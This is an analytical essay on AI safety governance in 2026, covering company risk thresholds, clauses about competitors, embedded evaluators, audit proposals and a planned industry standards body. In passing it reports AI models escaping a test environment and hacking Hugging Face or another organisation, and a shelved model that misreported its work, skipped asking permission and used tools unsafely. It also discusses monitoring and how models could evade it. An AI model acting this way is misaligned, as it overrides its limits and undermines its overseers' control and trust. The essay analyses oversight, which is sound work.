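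| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Names specific kinds of help, such as dual-use scientific protocols | Refers to uplift in "reference scenarios" |
| Internal review | Names three company councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Updating the safety argument | Google "will" update it | Google "may" update it if monitoring makes this necessary |

Suppose a model raised the pace of AI research to 2.3 times the 2020–2024 rate. An outsider could have argued under version 2.0 that it had passed the company's own example, but under version 3.0 Google decides whether 2.3 times is substantial. The vaguer wording could in principle let Google be stricter and act at 1.5 times, but outsiders can't predict what it will do. The revision wasn't a retreat in every respect. Google's framework was the only one of the 12 to cover all four kinds of risk that the researchers looked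 for, including harmful manipulation.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for Google's changes, whereas Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length. They also caution that a company can loosen its public wording without loosening its internal practice.

Some revisions look worse because of their timing. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and the final framework in August left those thresholds out. Anthropic narrowed the scope of its security requirements in version 2.2, on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced the release of Claude Opus 4 under those requirements. Neither sequence proves that the company changed its rule to suit its model, but outsiders have little evidence besides the dates when the same people write the rule, test the model and profit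 from its release.

### Clauses about competitors

Some policies allow a company to relax its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with a safety framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models added beyond the risk competitors' models already posed. The six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

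Under Anthropic's policy at the time, if a rival had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards, because the extra risk would be small. It would then also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. OpenAI's conditions are tighter. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

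The reasoning is sensible up to a point. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one chatbot, expensive safeguards on another may protect very few people. The careful company would also lose customers to the careless one, though Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks gives this as a reason.

Whether the argument works depends on what people do when a model refuses to help them. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack. Of these, 800 try a careful company's model first and 200 try a rival's model, which has no safeguards and helps everyone. The careful company has safeguards that stop 99% of attempts and is considering cheaper ones that would stop 50%.

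| Blocked people who switch to the rival (invented example) | People who get help, strong safeguards | People who get help, weaker safeguards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Half | 604 | 800 | 196 |
| None | 208 | 600 | 392 |

Weakening a model's safeguards is harmless only if everyone who would misuse it would otherwise use a rival's model. Williams and colleagues doubt this, because some people won't know that the rival's model is more helpful or will find it hard to use. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths. The argument that weaker safeguards are harmless fails more clearly when the danger is a model escaping human control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so a second careless company nearly doubles the risk.

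A company would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how good the rival's safeguards are. Companies keep many of their safeguards secret and struggle to evaluate even their own. Williams and colleagues add that it's hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had more fatal accidents.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow a decline in safeguards but not stop it, because OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards each time the rival did and still remain more protective. A company that writes its own criteria could instead fix its thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that this could put the company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

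### The case for leaving it to the companies

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They watch a model improve during training, can test versions the public never sees, and learn which tools and prompts bring out its abilities. A committee that had finalized its tests a year earlier would probably have missed what Anthropic learned by having Mythos Preview search real software.

Outside testers make mistakes too. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked another organisation's system over the internet. An independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu.

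Companies can also act quickly. Within days of tests suggesting that Astra might cross the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk. The published threshold helped by giving staff an agreed point at which to raise the alarm. A regulator could have moved as fast only with access to the unfinished model and the authority to intervene.

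Company frameworks have also helped governments. GovAI credits them with providing a foundation for the AI laws in California, New York and the EU. Without these frameworks, legislators starting in 2023 might have written worse laws.

OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer, after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it stopped certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on August 28. The response was fast and probably expensive. But the break-in happened during testing, so a threshold that a company applies only before release would have come too late to prevent it.

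Other companies' judgement didn't always match OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that only days before OpenAI discussed its pause, Anthropic had insisted it had no reason to slow down because its safeguards were strong enough. Both companies may have been right, since they were training different models with different protections, but there was no shared criterion anyone could use to check.

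Companies also have a strong interest in avoiding disaster. If a company's model helped cause an epidemic, the company could expect lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws, and its staff would face the epidemic too. Financially, though, a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn $10 billion by releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. If the disaster would bankrupt the company, its expected loss is $5 billion, so the release looks profitable even though the total expected damage is $50 billion. A company could therefore set its risk threshold too high even if it measured the risk perfectly.

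### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company made the decision because researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

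The model had also become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, considered it too unreliable to release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The best single piece of evidence for company-set criteria is that OpenAI gave up a more capable product shortly before its launch, while the company was preparing for an expected stock-market listing. The decision shows that commercial pressure does not always override such criteria.

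However, one case can't show how often the tests work, because that also depends on how many unsafe models the company has missed. OpenAI's success rate would be 100% if it has caught one unsafe model and missed none, but 10% if it has missed nine. A company can announce the models it catches, but the public learns about a miss only when an outsider finds the problem or the model causes harm.

The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet also didn't come from the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which crossed the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The two decisions are compatible, because OpenAI could restrict the most dangerous cyber abilities to trusted users, whereas dishonesty would affect anyone who used the model. But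 a reader of the framework would have been more likely to predict the opposite decisions. Anthropic likewise held back Mythos Preview, although its published thresholds would have allowed a release. In both cases the company was more cautious than its written criteria required, but outsiders can't hold a company to a judgement it hasn't written down.

OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to fix the flaws in GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. A harder test of company-set criteria would be a model that is honest, obedient and popular, but gives a little too much help to the rare user who is trying to grow a pathogen. Most of the harm from releasing that model would fall on people who had never been OpenAI's customers.

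## Is it enough for outsiders to do the testing?

Companies could keep writing their own criteria while independent bodies check whether each model meets them. An outside tester doesn't profit from the release, so it has less reason than the developer to run a weak test or treat an ambiguous result as a pass. The arrangement could also start quickly, since governments wouldn't first have to agree on a threshold.

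Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a nearly finished model shortly before release. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 came out, METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days and ran a few tests of its ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

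Testing at that stage comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, argued this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026). No test of a finished model could have caught the break-in at Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't examine those. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access equivalent to an employee's.

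### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also works on more limited terms with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

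A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Who controls the questions | Particular limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
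| METR at Anthropic | Safety practices, incidents and the alignment of models and training | Anthropic outlined the role; METR makes its own risk assessments | Narrow redactions; METR can disclose that they occurred |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four claims within an agreed scope | Conversations with staff need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI agreed to the run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI's general terms |
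| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Agreed scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through the models' internal activity | Work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI's general terms |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It may also pick up some unwanted habits at this stage of training, so METR's freedom to choose what to look for within a run is valuable.

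Outside testers' payment arrangements also vary. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Accenture's work for Anthropic is closer to ordinary consulting, in which the developer commissions and pays for the evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

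OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI had to approve each person. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She pointed out that employees tell outsiders what they are missing.

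Even when employees speak candidly, outside assessors may not be able to publish what they learn. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If an engineer told the team that a monitor had been off for a week, they could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or they established it another way. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

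The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will see at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models OpenAI has released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, which is a real safeguard if its members are willing to overrule executives.

Companies have reason to be careful about giving outsiders access, because an organisation holding several developers' secrets would be an attractive target. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

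### What METR could check

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can add, even without the new access. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable one that only its staff could use. In a section on whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic rated the risk low, up from very low in February.

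Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to do harm undetected. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about, and thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also expected its safeguards to stop at least some of the harm if these judgements were wrong.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, checking Anthropic's reasoning and evidence rather than running new tests on its models, and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They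 found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

Someone can accept the conclusion but reject much of the argument, as a hypothetical calculation shows. If a catastrophe requires a harmful aim, the ability to pursue it covertly and a failure of the safeguards, the risk is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

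| Invented example | Harmful aim | Able to pursue it covertly | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's estimate | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Reviewer doubts the alignment evidence and safeguards | 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Same doubts, much more capable model | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The reviewer in the second row still considers the risk small because the model can't do much covertly. That reason no longer holds in the third row, so the company would need its evidence about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewer found weak. A review that reported only the overall rating would not have shown this.

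The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which ordinary readers could not have discovered. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

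METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey. METR expected the company to revise the public report in response.

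A third review considered whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August report told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's stock-market filing, which rested on expected progress, came five days later.

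The public could read METR's judgement but not most of the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the risk under review. METR could at least list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. But readers who once had to trust Anthropic now have to trust METR, so METR's independence matters much more.

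### Whether companies act on the findings

A good evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The broadest evidence on whether anybody does comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Harvard's Belfer Center. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

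Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response from the company. They counted a response only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings that count as unanswered. A developer that fixed a flaw without crediting the people who found it would count as not responding, and security teams often have good reasons to keep a fix quiet. The remaining 25 cases, 14% of the total, are therefore a minimum. If companies silently fixed half of the other 154 problems, the true share would be 57%. Neither the public nor a government deciding whether voluntary testing works can tell which figure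 is closer to the truth.

Policymakers did little about the adverse findings. The Belfer Center researchers found some sign of policy uptake for 40 of the 211, but binding action in only one case. They recommend formal rules for responding to findings and later checking that the fixes worked, like those that regulators of food, medicines and transport already have.

Some findings do lead to visible changes. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported in October that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their tests began. OpenAI now monitors every run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But no law required this, and evaluators may have less success when a problem would be expensive to fix.

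### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw.

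METR has shown some independence by publicly criticising Anthropic's reasoning at least three times in 2026. Few people can judge a frontier model's training, and many of them probably know each other, so a strict ban on social ties might leave evaluators who are independent but can't tell when a test has gone wrong. Independence still doesn't give evaluators authority over the company. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access.

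Money is a smaller problem for METR than for many evaluators. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to mid-August, so it could probably manage financially if it fell out with one developer. But it would lose access to that developer's models, which no donor can replace. Evaluators might also hesitate to embarrass a developer that could one day buy them for a large sum. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which counts in its favour.

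On September 18, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, proposed remedies in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares the letter's five conditions with Transluce's pilot, which began with terms negotiated two months later.

| Condition in the letter | Transluce's terms with OpenAI |
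|---|---|
| Independence: editorial control, no ownership or other significant business, no payment that depends on the findings | Editorial control and no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to disagree publicly | One of four organisations that OpenAI chose |
| Transparency: direct contact with the board, and redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests | Direct contact with a board committee; OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information generally |
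| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | No OpenAI funding to lose; disputes can go to the board committee |
| Access like that of senior employees doing similar work, including private conversations with staff | Selected models, tests and records; less than an employee's access |

Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also disclose the terms on which it works, using the Forum's AEF-1 standard. The letter's signatories want such terms codified and enforced. At present, a developer that dislikes them can choose a less demanding evaluator.

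### From testing to auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) makes a fuller proposal. Auditors with secure access to private information would verify developers' safety claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including unreleased models, security against theft and how executives make decisions. It would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction.

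Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, because a long investigation justifies more confidence than a brief test. At level 1, which was the best practice when they wrote, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and examines more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so auditors cannot currently give enough assurance to a government that suspects a developer of lying.

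An audit also goes out of date. METR's October review covered the models Anthropic had in July, and the company had released newer ones by October. Under the proposal, each finding would have conditions attached and be withdrawn when those conditions no longer held. New reviews would follow major releases or serious incidents.

The proposal is also meant to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model. A company that can privately consult all five and publish the most favourable verdict would get a wrongful approval 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% if it had to accept the first auditor's verdict. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. A separate body would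 supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain business from such a system, but the proposed safeguards would restrict those organisations too.

A related idea, the independent verification organisation, has spread through American legislatures. This is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets specified requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses a fund that would separate the companies that pay for evaluations from the organisations that carry them out. The paper also argues that the field focuses too much on frontier models and catastrophes, and that the need for a check depends on how people use a model. The same model might need an independent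 evaluation when an employer uses it to screen job applicants, but not when someone uses it to draft emails.

That is a good reason to examine everyday uses, but it applies less well to the gravest risks. A model that can help someone grow a pathogen is dangerous whatever its intended use, especially if it is stolen. Evaluators still need to test the model itself for those risks.

California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency recognise verification organisations, but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues note that state and federal governments have not yet fully established or harmonised the criteria that verification organisations would apply.

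### What an auditor measures against

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises an objection that better access alone can't meet. Someone may read every document in a company and still lack a test that distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point to reporters, stressing expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Defenders of embedding can reply that evaluators often learn which test to run by having access, and METR needed it to see the examples that Anthropic had withheld. But a repeatable test also needs agreement on the procedure and on what result counts as failure.

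The two proposals disagree about who should set the criteria. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria, so that a company can't restrict them to checking the methods it has already chosen. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which systems need a check, and don't want verification organisations to decide which risks justify regulation. Both worries are reasonable. Auditors can't correct a lenient threshold if they can only apply the company's criteria. But if they write their own, they would be setting public policy without a public mandate, and might differ from one another as much as the companies do.

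If the companies control the criteria, they can change them between audits. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The revisions may have been improvements, but METR had no power to reject them.

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and trials show that each model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 40%. The first developer's threshold is an increase of 20 percentage points, and the second's is 40. Outside auditors would correctly report that the first model has crossed its developer's threshold and the second hasn't. Full access to staff, records and unreleased models might make the auditors more certain of the 30-point increase, but their verdicts on the two models would still be opposite.

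## Could an industry body or one government set the standard?

The auditors in that example would reach the same verdict if both developers had to use the same threshold, and that doesn't necessarily require a treaty. The developers could set up an organisation to write a shared standard, or a government with authority over them could impose its own. Companies and officials in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spent much of 2026 arguing over both options.

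### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

The industry plan that attracted the most attention came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed a US-led standards body for frontier models. His template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces the rules of Wall Street, monitors trading for manipulation, licenses the people who sell securities and resolves disputes. It has more power than a trade association because brokers must belong to it and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a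 FINRA for Frontier AI* that the rules of such a body legally bind its members. Members can appeal a decision to the supervising agency and then to a federal court, and the SEC can add or delete rules itself. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

Hassabis wants testing to be voluntary at first. Developers would give the body each frontier model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas like cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Developers would advise on the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that no company could train a model to pass them. Once the procedure had proved reliable, frontier models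 would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.

The requirement would cover foreign models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The body would choose a set of benchmarks. Models that scored highly enough on them would count as frontier, and the rest would be exempt. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis added that most of the board should be independent and that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

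Hassabis's plan would have one body choose the harms, tests and threshold. He leaves it to that body to decide how capable a model would have to be to fail, so a great deal depends on who sits on the board.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to reach a majority of 12. Thomas would give independent governors a lead of two or three seats on an AI board, so a united industry would also need to win over two of them. He would require each new independent governor to have the support of most industry governors and most sitting independents. That should produce governors the companies respect, but it would also let developers block a candidate they expected to be strict.

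His other safeguards are more reassuring. A levy on companies that sell computing power would pay for the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. The supervising agency could require the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date, and could write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. The agency would also decide which companies count as frontier developers, because existing members would be tempted to choose a definition that suited them. Thomas would start with any developer whose model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run rather than what the model can do, and he expects a capability test to replace it.

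The best argument for this sort of body over an ordinary agency may be that it can pay more. Thomas estimates that a first-rate AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same freedom over pay and procedure, but he notes that it never has, although it has repeatedly given that freedom to bodies like FINRA.

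### How the plan lost its supervisor

The idea initially had powerful supporters in Washington. Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, modelled on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The proposed body would have reported to the SEC. Thomas thought this a poor fit because the SEC knows how to supervise such organisations but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge a test of biological or cyber abilities.

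In September, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported CNN's finding that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also discussed founding a standards body, prompted by Hassabis's essay. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The talks began before Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

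By the end of the month, the three companies now intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had wanted a federal supervisor but changed their plan because a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

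| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Who must take part | All brokers | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
| Consequence of failing | Penalties, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | Later, no deployment in the US | Not settled |

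The body in the last column would be much weaker than FINRA. If the three founders agreed on a lenient threshold, no agency could make them tighten it, and a developer that disliked a strict one could stay outside. The body could still improve on the present arrangement, in which a developer can loosen its own threshold in private. A member would have to persuade two competitors to agree, and competitors usually like to see each other's models examined closely.

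A supervised industry body remains possible. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of that task force, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, attacked the whole approach in an essay Cohere published on September 13. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but objects to letting a few dominant Silicon Valley companies write them for everyone and decide how fast the technology advances. He calls this a cartel, which usually means competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves.

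Gomez's main precedent is the credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable ratings for its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold. It gave official status to three agencies and never published criteria for other firms to earn it. The companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three official agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. His second example is the exemption from competition law that European carmakers won in 1985, after arguing that modern cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

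The rating agencies are a useful warning about industry funding and control over entry. Hassabis also expects the industry to provide most of the standards body's funding, and an unsupervised body could decide for itself who qualifies as a frontier developer or an approved auditor. The analogy is weaker on competition. Each rating agency had a reason to be generous because an issuer that disliked its grade could go to another agency. A single standards body would have no rivals, but its auditors could face the same pressure if it certified several and let each developer choose among them.

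A cartel might also make the standard too lenient, because its members want to release their models, or too burdensome, because small competitors can't afford to comply. If testing cost $20 million a model, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier would remove most of this burden, but a small company would have to pay the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders.

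Gomez has commercial reasons to object. Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, which might start to demand a certificate that Cohere's larger competitors had designed. Cohere's safety framework also received the lowest score of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. But an outsider is also more likely to notice who has been left out, and his point about the SEC's missing criteria holds regardless of who makes it.

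Other critics worry more about the public than about competitors. Tom Wheeler, who used to chair the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, stresses the need to make sure that AI companies decide in the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Brookings, 2026). The objection applies even to a body with excellent engineers, because an organisation that answers to developers has no special claim to decide how much risk the public should accept.

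Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

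The suit is about a slowdown, and American courts are generally more tolerant of competitors who write technical standards together. But a standard that restricts releases is harder to separate from a slowdown, because if three companies agree that a model above a certain score must wait for better safeguards, they have agreed to delay a product. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown if the danger were serious enough. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until it does, he suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate at the government's request. Either route would involve the government in a plan that the companies had decided to pursue without it.

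### Federal testing in the United States

The US government already has a voluntary arrangement for testing frontier models before release. An executive order set it up in June 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it. National security agencies develop classified benchmarks for cyber abilities. If a model meets a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

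This gives the United States a government-written capability threshold, which neither California's law nor New York's contains. It covers only cyberattacks, so it would not catch a model that helped someone grow a pathogen. The threshold is also secret. Publishing the benchmarks would show attackers what to try and developers what to train for, but without them American voters can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, and developers can't be sure in advance which side of it a model will fall on.

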